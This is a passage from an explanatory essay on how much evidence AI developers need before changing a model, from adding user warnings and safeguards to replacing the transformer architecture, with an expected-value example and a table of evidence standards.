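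A developer who is unsure of the cause has reason to run experiments before making an expensive choice. Suppose switching costs 100 units and saves 300 if the architecture is at fault but nothing if it isn't. The developer should switch only if the chance that the architecture is at fault is above one-third. If the chance is 20%, the developer shouldn't switch, but an experiment that settled the question would be worth up to 40 units, because it would have a one-in-five chance of leading to a net saving of 200. Matched pairs cost so little compared with the largest training runs that developers who are unsure should pay for them now.

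### How much evidence each change needs

A cheap change that is easy to undo needs less evidence than an expensive one.

| Change | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Warn users about likely errors | A measured error rate in that kind of use |
| Reward models for declining when unsure | A trial in which wrong answers fall by more than enough to make up for lost right ones |
| Add checks around the model | A test of the whole system, including how often the checks themselves fail |
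| Keep a general-purpose model out of a task | Failure to show that it meets the standard for that task |
| Replace the architecture | Matched pairs at several sizes, a successful advance prediction, and a gain that cheaper changes can't provide |

One careful study of the product is enough to justify a warning. It doesn't matter whether the errors come from the network or its training, or whether larger models will make the same errors, because the company can change the warning when it changes the model.

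Changes to rewards and safeguards need an experiment because they have drawbacks. For example, staff may stop checking a model's work if they think software has already checked it. But these experiments are quick, and a company can test the result on its own tasks without knowing how models behave in general.

When a mistake could kill someone or cause irreversible damage, the burden of proof should fall on the company that wants to use the model, and a lack of evidence that the model is reliable enough is a reason not to use it. Princeton University recommends setting reliability thresholds before an agent moves from testing to real use, with stricter ones for agents that handle money than for internal research assistants. It also recommends repeating the tests regularly, because an update can make a model less reliable even if it becomes more accurate. A lower standard may be enough where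 a person reviews every output before it takes effect.

Replacing the architecture needs the most evidence, and the alternative must be compared with a well-trained transformer. Otherwise, it could look better only because developers had trained the transformer to guess. If five developers with different data and methods each trained a matched pair of models, and the alternative was more reliable in every pair, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Two equally reliable architectures would produce that result only about 3% of the time. If the alternative's advantage also held in a larger model as predicted, developers would have good reason to switch, at least for the tasks they had tested.
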